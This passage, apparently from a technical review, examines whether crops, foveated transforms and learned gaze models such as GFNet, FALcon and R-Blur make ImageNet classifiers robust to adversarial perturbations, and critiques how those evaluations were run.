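| Network (top-5 accuracy) | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked image, crop around the object | Attacked image, three salient crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% |

However, the attack behind this table looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so it stops as soon as the network is wrong. If the true class leads by 10 points and the perturbation takes away 10.1, a crop that removes a tenth of the perturbation's effect restores the correct answer. After the crop, perturbations had to be about five times larger to cause errors with this attack, and five to eight times larger with one based on the sign of the gradient. On the linear account, a factor of five means that the crop removed about 80% of the effect, but an attacker who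 can use perturbations well above the minimum size can still cause errors. With perturbations of a fixed size, at or just below the limit of visibility, the crops raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points instead of more than 70.

The attacker also had no influence on where the crops fell. Human annotators drew the boxes around the objects, and a classifier in real use wouldn't have their help. The salient crops came from a model that predicts where people look, and its maps stayed stable under attack. According to the paper, this is because the attack targeted the classification and not the saliency map. The attack therefore never targeted the gaze route described in the previous section.

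One experiment computed the perturbation on the cropped object itself, which reduced AlexNet's accuracy on such crops from 81.9% to 1.75%. Cropping therefore offers no protection when the attacker knows where the crop will be. Shifting the crop so that 12% of it was background restored accuracy to 76.8%, and pasting the attacked object back into its photograph restored it to 75.1%. The paper concludes that a defender can always switch to a crop that the attacker did not plan for, but this works only if the attacker plans for a single crop. An attacker who knows the range of possible crops can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to optimise the perturbation's average effect across them, as attackers later did against defences that crop and rescale at random.

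### GFNet and FALcon

The paper ends by suggesting that a model that combines several fixations, like the recurrent attention model, may be more robust. Nine years later, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy tested this idea on ImageNet with two existing models built for other purposes.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Glance and Focus*, built GFNet to save computation. It begins with a glance, shrinking a 224 × 224 pixel photograph to 96 × 96. Processing the smaller image takes 18% of the computation needed for the full photograph. Each later look is a 96 × 96 crop of the original at full resolution. One convolutional network encodes the glance and another encodes the crops. After every look, a recurrent classifier merges the results into a new prediction.

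In GFNet, a separate recurrent network chooses the centre of the next crop. Its reward during training is the increase in the probability of the correct class from one crop to the next, so it learns to pick regions that add useful information to the earlier crops. GFNet samples the centre from a Gaussian during training but always uses the mean at test time, so the same image always produces the same sequence of crops. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore predict the sequence exactly.

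*Exploring Foveation and Saccade for Improved Weakly-Supervised Localization* (Ibrayev, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALcon, originally to draw boxes around objects. One network expands the window or moves on to another starting point. It decides about each of the four edges independently, so one step can push several of them outwards. It learns from boxes produced by an existing localisation method, and in half of the training images it starts outside the box so that it learns when to move on.

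In the robustness tests, FALcon starts from a grid of 20 fixation points. Windows grown from several of these points may cover the same object. FALcon keeps the window with the highest confidence, resizes that region and passes it to a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional classifier. The other fixation points help to find the region, but the final classification uses only that crop.

### The transfer tests

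Mukherjee and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon=8/255$, in ten steps of 2/255. They computed every perturbation on an ordinary surrogate network. Besides PGD, they used three variants designed to transfer better. The first adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The second, variance tuning, also corrects the gradient with gradients from nearby images. The third spreads each change over a small patch of pixels.

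The table gives top-1 accuracy. ResNet-34 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network of a different design.

| Model under test | Clean | PGD from ResNet-34 | Momentum attack from ResNet-34 | PGD from DenseNet-121 | PGD from ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 31.46% | 20.20% | 30.91% | 0.00% |
| FALcon | 72.97% | 49.83% | 37.01% | 43.19% | 31.73% |
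| GFNet | 75.88% | 57.82% | 48.60% | 55.59% | 51.85% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 47.91% | 47.63% | 47.37% | 47.63% | 47.68% |

(For FALcon under PGD from ResNet-50, the preprint's main table has 37.54%. A table in its supplement gives 31.73% and assigns 37.54% to a more lenient way of scoring, so the lower figure is probably the right one.)

In the last column, the surrogate is the ordinary ResNet-50 itself, so the baseline faces a white-box attack while GFNet and FALcon face a transfer attack. The baseline's 0% therefore doesn't show how the three would rank under equal conditions. A second test by Mukherjee and colleagues has a fairer baseline, a ResNet-50 with different weights, trained by a method that mixes pieces of several images. The test used 1,000 images and LGV, an attack that builds many variants of the surrogate by moving its weights around. Under PGD with LGV,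 this ResNet-50 kept 13.1% accuracy, FALcon kept 34.7% and GFNet kept 49.0%. So FALcon and GFNet both resist perturbations from a ResNet-50 better than another ResNet-50 does.

In the last column, FALcon uses a pretrained ResNet-50 classifier without fine-tuning for the task, and it may well have the same weights as the surrogate. If so, the attacker lacked only the crop, and cropping and resizing alone caused the rise from 0% to about 32%. That would repeat the 2015 finding at a fixed and larger budget, with a much smaller recovery.

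These attacks are mild. PGD from ResNet-34 lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.28 points, and GFNet, which has no defence, still finishes 10 points above it. GFNet leads because its clean accuracy is higher and the attack doesn't remove that advantage. With momentum added to the attack, the lead falls to about one point, and with variance tuning GFNet falls behind, at 41.17% against 47.16%. The perturbation budget is the same in all three cases, so the ranking depends on how well the perturbation transfers. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues also lost very little accuracy to a transfer attack and far more to a white-box attack.

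The advantage nearly disappears in some cases when the surrogate is a different kind of network. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried an attack designed for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. They used three transformers as surrogates and another sample of 1,000 images. Plain ResNet-50 kept 32.0%, 13.3% and 10.3% accuracy against the three surrogates respectively, and GFNet kept 35.0%, 22.5% and 15.8%. FALcon kept 21.0% against the first surrogate, 11 points less than ResNet-50, and was less than two points ahead of it against the other two. FALcon's clean accuracy on this sample was about 8 points lower than ResNet-50's, which explains part of the deficit.

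### How much shrinking does by itself

GFNet differs from ResNet-50 in several ways: it processes small images, its encoders were trained on small images, it takes several glimpses of each image, and it selects their locations. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave shrunken images to the plain ResNet-50, which helps separate the effects of these differences.

Shrinking an image averages neighboring pixels, and the more it shrinks, the more of a perturbation tends to cancel out. Reducing an image from 224 to 128 pixels in width merges about three old pixels into each new one. If the attacker's changes to those three had independent random signs and the resizing averaged them evenly, a perturbation of 8 levels would typically leave a change of about 4.6. At 96 pixels, each new pixel merges more than five old ones, and about 3.4 levels would remain. Real perturbations aren't random, but they often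 vary from pixel to pixel, and they were computed for a network that receives them at full size.

In the middle rows of the table below, the evaluators compute the attack on the full-size image. They then shrink the attacked image for ResNet-50, while GFNet makes its own glance and crops from it. In the last two rows, they shrink the image first and compute the attack at the smaller size. All attacks use PGD with the settings given above. GFNet comes in two versions, one for each glimpse size.

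| Order of steps | Surrogate | ResNet-50, 96 px | GFNet, 96 px | ResNet-50, 128 px | GFNet, 128 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 52.42% | 75.88% | 64.42% | 76.70% |
| Attack, then shrink | ResNet-34 | 46.03% | 57.82% | 54.10% | 55.46% |
| Attack, then shrink | ResNet-50 | 46.00% | 51.85% | 51.41% | 45.98% |
| Shrink, then attack | ResNet-34 | 13.24% | 34.40% | 19.64% | 36.24% |
| Shrink, then attack | ResNet-50 | 0.30% | 17.96% | 0.13% | 12.12% |

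When the attacker computes the perturbation on ResNet-50 itself, the network scores 0% on the full-size attacked images. Shrinking those images to 128 pixels raises its score to 51.41%, with the same weights, a single look and no gaze policy. GFNet scores 45.98% at the same glimpse size, although it is 12 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images. Relative to their own clean accuracies, ResNet-50 loses 13 points and GFNet loses 31.

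Under attack at 96 pixels, GFNet leads the plain ResNet-50 by about 6 points, but on clean images of that size it leads by more than 23. ResNet-50 never trained on such small images and handles them badly even without an attack. In the transfer tests with the ResNet-34 surrogate, GFNet led by 26 points when ResNet-50 received the full-size attacked image. That lead shrinks to 12 points when both models work at 96 pixels, and to little more than one point at 128.

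So an ordinary network can get most of the reported gain by shrinking its input, and at 128 pixels there is no sign that choosing where to look adds anything. GFNet's crops may even hurt it here, because only its first glance shrinks the image. The later crops come from the full-resolution original, so they contain the perturbation without any averaging. This is a guess, because Mukherjee and colleagues scored only the last prediction. Comparing the prediction after the glance with the one after the last crop would test it. An evaluator could also replace the chosen crops with random ones to isolate the effect of choosing the location. GFNet's encoders should be somewhat prepared for this, since the first stage of their training uses random crops.

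Attacking the image at the smaller size removes the benefit of shrinking. An attacker who works on the 128-pixel image can change every pixel the network receives by the full 8 levels, and no later averaging weakens the changes. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, GFNet's accuracy drops from 45.98% to 12.12%. The attacker knows only the image size GFNet works with, not its weights or gaze policy.

GFNet keeps some advantage even then. With the ResNet-34 surrogate, where the attack uses neither model's gradients, GFNet at 128 pixels keeps 47% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 30%. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as support for learning at a reduced resolution, which is plausible because GFNet's encoders were trained at that size and the baseline was not. A ResNet-50 trained on 128-pixel images would be the natural control. The choice of location can hardly explain the result, because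 the attacked image is already as small as one of GFNet's glimpses, which presumably leaves the gaze policy little to choose from.

### Whether several fixation points fail together

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the robustness also comes partly from the perturbation being uneven across the image, so that it spoils the view from some fixation points but not others. They illustrate this with maps of FALcon's starting points. On attacked images, FALcon finds a candidate object from fewer starting points and labels fewer of the candidates correctly, but it still labels some correctly in the examples shown.

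FALcon's prediction normally counts as correct only if its most confident box yields the right class. If a right answer from any candidate box counts instead, accuracy against PGD examples generated on ResNet-34 rises from 49.83% to 53.76%. No real system could use this lenient rule, because picking the correct box requires knowing the answer, so about 4 points is the most that choosing better among the existing boxes could add. On the remaining 46% of images, no candidate box was right. FALcon would have misclassified many of those images without an attack, but the small rise suggests that a perturbation that fools the most confident box usually fools the others too.

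In individual cases, FALcon's answer can depend on where it starts. In one attacked picture, it was right when it started on the animal's body and wrong when it started on either side of a region that had misled ResNet-50. In a picture of a goldfish with the perturbation spread more evenly, it was right from only one of the tested positions, near the head. These two images are hand-picked and support the argument only as far as an attacker leaves some view intact. PGD wasn't optimized to spoil every view, because its surrogate model used only one.

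One of the maps also shows that the attack disrupted part of FALcon's search. On the attacked image, a starting point far from the object led to a false detection that did not occur on the clean image. This disruption was accidental, because the surrogate had no mechanism for choosing locations. An attack aimed at the search could presumably disrupt it more often.

### From the preprint to the journal version

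The 2024 preprint summarises its results as two to three times greater robustness, but that ratio depends heavily on how far the baseline's accuracy falls. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, GFNet's accuracy under PGD is 1.8 times that of ResNet-50, and FALcon's is 1.6 times. Under the variance-tuned attack, GFNet's is 3.5 times, mainly because ResNet-50 drops to 11.61%. GFNet's lead in percentage points changes much less, from 26 under PGD to 30 under the variance-tuned attack.

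The abstract of the 2025 journal version by Mukherjee and colleagues makes a more modest claim, a gain of "2-21 %" in accuracy, again under transfer attacks. It doesn't name the attacks or surrogates behind that range. If the figures are percentage points, the upper end is below GFNet's best results in the preprint, and the lower end is close to no gain. The abstract still gives a ratio of 1.5 to 2, but now for ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers. No attacker altered those photographs, so the result concerns a different kind of robustness.

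The preprint's conclusion leaves specialised white-box attacks to future work, but even a simple one would be informative for GFNet. Because GFNet's crops are deterministic, an attacker could run the model once, hold the crop positions fixed, backpropagate through the glance and all the crops, and update the positions after every step. The gradients would omit the perturbation's effect on where the model looks, but a similar shortcut was enough to defeat Saccader.

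*SAFER-AiD* (2025) uses a learned gaze policy to collect several glimpses, each sharp in the middle and coarse elsewhere. It then reconstructs a whole image from them and passes it to an unmodified classifier. The paper reports better robustness on ImageNet for several classifiers and against several types of attack. A white-box test of this design would have to pass gradients through both the glimpses and the reconstruction.

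Mukherjee, Ravikumar and Roy (2026), in *From Clutter to Clarity*, trained classifiers on crops around annotated objects instead of whole photographs, shifting the fixation point at random. The average L2 perturbation needed to change a prediction grew by about 62%. That figure isn't comparable with the accuracies above, which use another norm and a fixed perturbation budget, and a very small perturbation may still be small after a 62% increase. But the classifier is an ordinary network with no gaze policy, so standard PGD can test it directly.

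## Foveated images: sharp at one point, coarse elsewhere

A foveated image keeps the whole scene, unlike a crop. Most experiments on foveation and robustness apply foveation as an image transform before an ordinary classifier. The designer sets the fixation points in advance, or a separate network predicts them. Models with preset points are much easier to test than GFNet or FALcon, because PGD can use the complete gradient.

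### Retinal warping and cortical crops

Reddy and colleagues tested two kinds of foveation, one modelled on the retina and one on the visual cortex. (Their first author, Manish Reddy Vuyyuru, signed the preprint as Reddy, and later papers cite the published version under Vuyyuru.)

Retinal warping resamples the image around a fixation point. In polar coordinates centred there, the output pixel at radius $r'$ and angle $\theta$ takes its value from radius $g(r')$ in the original:

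$$x'(r',\theta)=x\big(g(r'),\theta\big).$$

$g$ rises slowly near the fixation point, so a few original pixels fill a large area of the output. It rises quickly further out, so the output omits detail there. The warped image is the same size as the original (320 × 320 pixels for ImageNet photographs) and is the input to a standard ResNet-18.

The cortical model takes four square crops around the fixation point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and shrinks the larger three to 40 × 40. The sensor of the recurrent attention model does much the same. Each crop has its own small convolutional branch, and a final layer classifies the image from the combined features. The four branches together need about as much computation as one ResNet.

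In training, both models receive each image from one random fixation point. At test time, they average the class scores over the centre and four points towards the corners. The two baselines are a plain ResNet-18 on the whole image and the same network averaged over five overlapping 224-pixel crops, which controls for the benefit of averaging. On clean ImageNet photographs, the warping model reaches 62.90% accuracy, higher than the plain network (59.46%) and the five crops (61.28%), while the cortical model reaches only 56.32%.

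Both transforms restrict the patterns an L∞ attacker can create in the transformed image, but they don't reduce the largest possible change to a pixel, because a uniform shift survives averaging. Where the warp magnifies the image, adjacent output pixels draw on the same original pixel, so they can't change in opposite directions. Fine-grained patterns average out when the cortical model shrinks a crop sixfold. The attacker also needs one perturbation that works on the average over five fixation points.

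### Gains at small budgets

Most of the attacks were L∞ PGD with 5 steps of $\varepsilon/3$. Across attack settings, the gain over the better baseline ranged from about 0 to 30 percentage points for budgets up to $\varepsilon = 0.02$. *Supplementary Material for Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) adds a much longer attack on ImageNet10, with 1,000 steps of $\varepsilon/20$. ImageNet10 is a subset of ten hand-picked classes that look very different from one another, such as pandas and snakes.

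| Budget ε (L∞) | In levels out of 255 | Plain ResNet | Five plain crops | Retinal warping | Cortical crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.4% | 91.2% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 86.4% | 82% (500 steps) |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 19.2% | 15.4% | 43.4% | 41.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 6.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, warping more than doubles the accuracy of the plain network. Accuracy falls to 6.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and to almost zero at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images, so 6.8% would be 34 images.

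Some of the settings behind the range of 0 to 30 points were lenient. Several tests counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the true class out of the top three of ten classes. The warped model's accuracy was 60.0% under that rule after 5-step PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but 7.6% under the ordinary rule after 20 steps.

On CIFAR-10, both foveated models beat the baselines at small budgets, but at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ every model without adversarial training had about 0% accuracy. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's group kept 31.26% at that budget under 5-step PGD. The tests included no budget between 0.01 and 0.05, so they don't show how accurate the foveated models were at the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

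### Which part of the transform helps

Reddy and colleagues then removed parts of each mechanism and repeated the attacks on ImageNet10 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. To test whether resampling alone was enough, they enlarged the five plain crops uniformly. This model did worse than the better baseline, even though it does nearly the same thing as the 2015 crops of the previous section, which restored most of AlexNet's accuracy. The 2015 attacker ignored the crop, while here the gradient passed through it, and the benefit disappeared.

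Reddy and colleagues conclude that uneven sampling is the main cause of the gain. They speculate that it makes the network learn larger-scale features, which are harder to disturb. The control leaves some doubt about the cause, because enlarging a 224-pixel crop to 320 pixels magnifies it by only about 1.4, while the warp presumably magnifies its centre far more. A uniform control with stronger magnification would show whether the gain comes from the unevenness or just from the magnification.

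Splitting the cortical model into branches without different scales either left its robustness unchanged or reduced it. Blurring the plain crops improved robustness slightly. Using only the largest crop, shrunk to 40 × 40, gave part of the gain, so the combination of scales seems to account for the rest. Warping the image before taking the cortical crops was no better than using only one of the two methods.

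### Whether the attacks were strong enough

The preprint by Reddy and colleagues used at most 20 PGD steps, and two of the four conference reviewers doubted that this was enough. One asked for at least 250 steps with a step size of about $\varepsilon/20$, and for a larger test of the gradient-free Boundary Attack. In the published version, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the cortical model's accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ from 11.8% to 9.4% and changed no other result by more than one percentage point.

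Most of the usual checks also showed no sign of gradient masking. Accuracy fell to about zero under very large budgets, and PGD was always at least as effective as a single-step attack. On images that the plain ResNet and the warped model both classified correctly, a direct targeted attack with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ reduced the warped model's accuracy to 56.1%, while perturbations transferred from the plain ResNet reduced it to 93.3%.

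Two of the checks are weaker evidence. In the first, Vuyyuru and colleagues applied BPDA with the identity function in place of the warp, and it did worse than ordinary PGD on the two images they tried. But a warp moves the image's content, so the identity assigns gradients to the wrong pixels, and BPDA would have failed whether or not the real gradients were masked. In the second, they ran the Boundary Attack for 10,000 steps on ten images, and it found larger perturbations than PGD did. As the reviewer pointed out, it should have done about as well as PGD with enough steps, so 10,000 were probably too few.

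That reviewer nevertheless raised the rating from rejection to marginal acceptance, because nothing in the design suggested masked gradients. The other sceptical reviewer still thought the evidence was too weak to claim robustness to adversarial attacks. Both positions are reasonable. The gain survived a much longer attack with full gradients, which is true of few glimpse models, but it exists only for perturbations of a few levels at most. Each accuracy also comes from a single trained network, so how much the gain varies between training runs is unknown.

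### How R-Blur degrades an image

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, left the geometry of the image alone and reduced its sharpness and colour instead. Their transform, R-Blur, works as follows for a fixation point $(x_f,y_f)$ and a visual field of width $W$:

1. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, in imitation of the random firing of photoreceptors, and makes a colour copy and a grey copy.
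2. It computes each pixel's eccentricity, which is its distance from the fixation point as a share of the field: $e=\max(|x-x_f|,|y-y_f|)/W$. Because of the maximum, pixels of equal eccentricity form squares rather than circles, which speeds up the blurring.
3. It converts eccentricity into two acuity values based on measurements of human vision. Colour acuity $D_C$ is highest at the fixation point and falls with distance. Grey acuity $D_R$ rises with distance, but only to 0.12.
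4. It blurs each copy with a Gaussian whose width at a given pixel is $0.05\,W(1-D)$, using the acuity $D$ of that copy.
5. It mixes the two copies, weighting each by its acuity at that pixel.

With a field of 224 pixels, a pixel with a colour acuity of 0.5 gets a blur with a standard deviation of 5.6 pixels. The grey copy is always blurred by at least 9.9 pixels. Far from the fixation point, where $D_C$ might be 0.06 and $D_R$ 0.12, the result is one third colour and two thirds grey. To save time, R-Blur groups the acuity values into a few bins and applies one blur per bin. The model can also enlarge the region in focus, and a width of 48 pixels worked best.

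During training, networks that use R-Blur receive random fixation points. At test time, the points come from DeepGaze-III, a network trained to predict where people look. DeepGaze-III starts from the top left corner and computes a heat map from the foveated image. The procedure draws the next fixation point at random from this map, then masks the surrounding area so that the points don't cluster. After five fixations, the classifier averages its scores.

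### R-Blur against other defences

Shah and Raj attacked R-Blur with 25 steps of APGD, the version of PGD from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. They compared R-Blur with retinal warping, using the original code, and with three other defences. The first is VOneBlock, from Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*. It has no fixation point and replaces the first layers of a network with a model of the primary visual cortex, made up of fixed filters for striped patterns, nonlinearities modelled on two types of cell, and a noise generator. The second defence averages the scores over five slightly rotated, shifted and sheared copies of the image. The third is a fast form of adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.008$ under L∞.

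The table gives accuracies for ImageNet and for Ecoset, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in 565 classes. The accuracy under attack is an average over several budgets, from 0.002 to 0.008 under L∞ and from 0.5 to 2 under L2.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Ecoset, clean | Ecoset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 70.3% | 0.1% | 71.2% | 0.8% |
| Five random affine copies | 68.3% | 2.0% | 67.6% | 3.6% |
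| Retinal warping | 67.7% | 2.2% | 71.1% | 4.5% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 11.9% | 72.0% | 16.1% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% | 63.3% | 23.8% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 43.5% | 61.1% | 47.5% |

On ImageNet, R-Blur loses about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training does, and its accuracy under attack is well under half that of adversarial training. R-Blur's accuracy also falls steeply as attacks get stronger, which its average doesn't show. On the two large datasets, its accuracy is 35% to 44% at the smallest budgets ($\varepsilon = 0.002$ under L∞, half a level out of 255) but only 18% to 22% when the budget doubles. R-Blur does lead on common corruptions such as fog and compression, which aren't designed to fool the model. Its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images is 39.0%, compared with 34.2% for adversarial training, which barely improves on the plain network's 33.6%.

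Little of the earlier gain from warping appears in this comparison. On ImageNet10 it added 24 points at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. Here it adds about two on average, no more than a few random rotations and shifts do. The experiments differ in many respects:

- **Data:** Shah and Raj used 1,000 classes and images of 224 pixels, where Reddy and colleagues had mostly used ten distinct classes and 320 pixels.
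- **Budget:** the new figure is an average over two norms and several budgets.
- **Attack:** 25 steps of APGD replaced what had mostly been 5 steps of PGD.
- **Model:** the network was a wider ResNet variant, and the fixation points came from DeepGaze-III instead of a preset list.

The longer attack is unlikely to be the main reason, since 1,000 steps of PGD hardly reduced the gain on ImageNet10. The number of classes probably matters more. With ten distinct classes, the plain ResNet still had 19% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.005$. On the full ImageNet, the plain network's average was close to zero, although most of the L∞ budgets were smaller. Warping helps in a narrow range of budgets just above where an ordinary network fails, and on ImageNet that range may lie below most of the budgets tested. Averaging can obscure a gain at the smallest budget, but only a limited one. If the average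 covered six settings and the warped model scored zero in five of them, an average of 2.2% would mean 13% in the sixth.

### Fixation points that stayed fixed during the attack

The attack could not influence the predicted fixation points. According to an appendix, Shah and Raj computed the points for R-Blur and retinal warping on the unattacked images and did not update them during or after the attack. The 17.2% therefore applies to a model that is given five fixation points from the unattacked image, whereas a deployed system would have to run DeepGaze-III on the attacked one.

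Recomputing the points could change the result in either direction. A perturbation tuned to five particular points may be less effective when they move, as in the 2015 experiments with shifted crops. But an attacker could also target DeepGaze-III. Its image features come from the same R-Blur network that classifies the image, so one perturbation could disturb both the predicted points and the classification. Because the points are drawn at random from the heat map, the attacker's gradient would need the extra REINFORCE term described in the section on gradients.

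In another experiment, Shah and Raj ran the model from 49 fixation points on a grid and counted an image as correct if any of them gave the right class. Clean accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on ImageNet and 11 on Ecoset, and for some images only a few fixation points worked. Like FALcon's lenient scoring, this rule requires knowing the answer, but the results show that the prediction often depends on where the model looks. The results under attack are harder to interpret because Shah and Raj computed a separate perturbation for each fixation point. A real attacker produces a single image, so a defender wouldn't have 49 versions to choose from.

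Their other precautions are more convincing. They drew R-Blur's noise once and reused it for every test image, so that randomness would not interfere with the gradient. Using 50 attack steps instead of 25 lowered accuracy by just 0.1 points, and replacing R-Blur's gradient with the identity weakened the attack. They also averaged ten gradients per step with EOT and found no difference. However, if the noise stayed fixed in that test, all ten gradients were identical, so averaging them could not have changed the result. They list no gradient-free attack among their precautions.

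### Noise, blur and desaturation

R-Blur combines several changes, and training with noise contributes more to its robustness than foveation does. Shah and Raj removed the components one at a time on a ten-class subset of Ecoset, using L∞ attacks with $\varepsilon = 0.008$. The complete model reached about 45% accuracy, while an ordinary network is close to zero. Removing the training noise reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing the distance-dependent blur, then by using a single central fixation point instead of five. Keeping full colour made only a small difference.

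Blur seems to help much only when it varies with distance from the fixation point. A uniform blur of 10.5 pixels, nearly the maximum in R-Blur, improved robustness very slightly and reduced clean accuracy. The amount of blur hardly matters, though. Step 4 uses a factor of 0.05, but raising the factor above 0.01 had no significant effect on clean or attacked accuracy, and at 0.01 no pixel gets a blur of more than about 2.2 pixels. Adding more noise raised attacked accuracy further while reducing clean accuracy only a little.

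VOneBlock and R-Blur, the two biologically inspired models that did well, both add noise, while retinal warping does not. R-Blur's 15-point lead over warping therefore doesn't show that blurring is a better form of foveation, since the noise could explain the difference. A fair test would train the warped network with the same noise, then run the same attack on it and on a network with noise but no foveation.

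### What the certificates cover

Shah and Raj did compare R-Blur with a network trained on noise alone, but by certification instead of attack. They used randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one that labels many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the winning class gets at least a share $p>1/2$ of the copies. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

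$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The share has to be estimated, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, here 99.9%. With 100,000 copies that all receive the same label, $p$ is at least 0.99993 and $R$ is about $3.8\sigma$, the largest radius that the method can certify. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least that $R$.

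Shah and Raj trained both networks with $\sigma = 0.125$ and certified 200 images from each dataset. When they certified with the same noise, which allows radii up to about 0.5, the network trained on noise alone did slightly better than R-Blur. With twice as much noise and radii up to about 1, R-Blur led by more than 10 points on ImageNet at the largest radius. R-Blur trained without noise still had more than half the certified accuracy of the version trained with noise. So foveation itself contributes to certified accuracy, mainly when the noise is stronger than in training. This is consistent with the mechanism, since blurring averages out independent noise.

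The problem of frozen fixations doesn't affect these guarantees, because the certified models used preset points at the centre, or at the centre and corners. But the guarantees cover only small perturbations. A 224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by a third of a level. An L∞ perturbation of 0.002 can have an L2 norm of 0.78, and one of 0.008 a norm of 3.1, so the certificates can't confirm R-Blur's accuracy at the larger L∞ budgets. They also apply to the smoothed classifier with its 100,000 votes, which isn't the model that Shah and Raj attacked.

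### Foveated texture and newer models

Peripheral vision can also be imitated without blur. According to Shah and Raj, a 2021 workshop paper by Gant, Banburski and Deza changes the textures in the periphery so that people looking at the fixation point can't tell the result from the original. Gant and colleagues report 40% accuracy under 5-step PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.005$. Shah and Raj compare this with almost 50% for R-Blur under an attack with a larger budget and more steps, but they don't name the dataset behind the 40%, so the comparison is weak evidence of which transform is better.

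*FOVI* (2026) fits a foveated sensor to pretrained vision transformers to save computation, and reports better accuracy than uniform sampling with the same resources. *Enhancing Vision Robustness to Adversarial Attacks through Foveal-Peripheral and Saccadic Mechanisms* (Liu, Tso and colleagues, 2025) reports strong robustness with random fixation points and more with trained ones, but its conference abstract doesn't specify the attack, its budget or the resulting accuracy.

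*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that adds information from the wider surroundings, at three scales, to every token (the vector that represents one image patch). A gate in each block of the network then compares two scores for each token, and the block processes only the tokens that pass. Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that every location gets the same treatment, so the image has no coarse periphery. The model is closer to hard attention over patches than to the transforms above.

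The gate raises the same problem as the frozen gaze. All the attacks ran on the model with its hard comparison, which has zero gradient. In training, the model replaces the comparison with a differentiable substitute. An attacker could have used that substitute for BPDA, but the evaluation did not include this attack. The table shows results on 100 ImageNet classes for DeiT-S, an ordinary transformer, and for versions of the new model with different targets for the share of tokens the gate passes. All attacks use $\varepsilon = 8/255$ under L∞.

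| Model | Clean | One step from a random start | APGD, 10 steps | Momentum attack, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9% | 21.9% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| All tokens (no selection) | 84.5% | 34.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| Half the tokens | 81.9% | 24.9% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| A fifth of the tokens | 75.4% | 32.0% | 46.7% | 16.6% |

Without selection, the model is slightly weaker than DeiT-S under APGD, so the multi-scale tokens alone give no protection against that attack. Accuracy under APGD then rises as the gate passes fewer tokens. The gate may be removing harmful tokens, but gradient masking would produce the same trend. In the last row, with a fifth of the tokens, a single-step attack reduces accuracy to 32.0%, while ten steps of APGD reduce it only to 46.7%. This is a warning sign of masking, because the ten-step attack should normally be the stronger one, as it is for DeiT-S.

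Akkaya and colleagues report a 27% improvement in adversarial robustness. This is the relative increase in average accuracy across all the attacks, from 26.3% to 33.3%, and those averages are correct only if they also include a test with random noise. The strongest attack in the table, which uses momentum, is a better guide to robustness. Under that attack, the version that processes half the tokens has 3.1% accuracy, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary transformer.

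## Learned eye movements

In the foveated models above, the fixation points came from a preset list or a separate network. In *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a model that learns where to look as it learns to classify, and that gathers evidence over several glimpses. They paired the same gaze policy with three samplers, which helps separate the effect of moving the gaze from the effect of how each glimpse is sampled.

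### Two streams and three samplers

The model has a gaze stream, which picks the fixation points, and a recognition stream, which classifies the image from the glimpses. The gaze stream receives the whole image at a reduced size of 128 × 128 pixels. Its convolutional layers produce a saliency map, which scores every location as a candidate for the next look. A mask then lowers the scores of places the model has already visited, a rule called inhibition of return:

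$$M_t=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-\sum_{\tau<t}G_\tau\Big).$$

$G_\tau$ is a Gaussian bump of height 1 centred on the fixation point of look $\tau$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After one look, the mask is 0 at the visited point, about 0.39 one standard deviation away, and close to 1 far away. The model multiplies the saliency map by the mask, turns the result into probabilities with a softmax, and samples the next fixation point from them.

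The gaze stream learns through REINFORCE. Its reward for look $t$ is the amount by which that look lowers the classification loss,

$$r_t=L(p_{t-1},y)-L(p_t,y),$$

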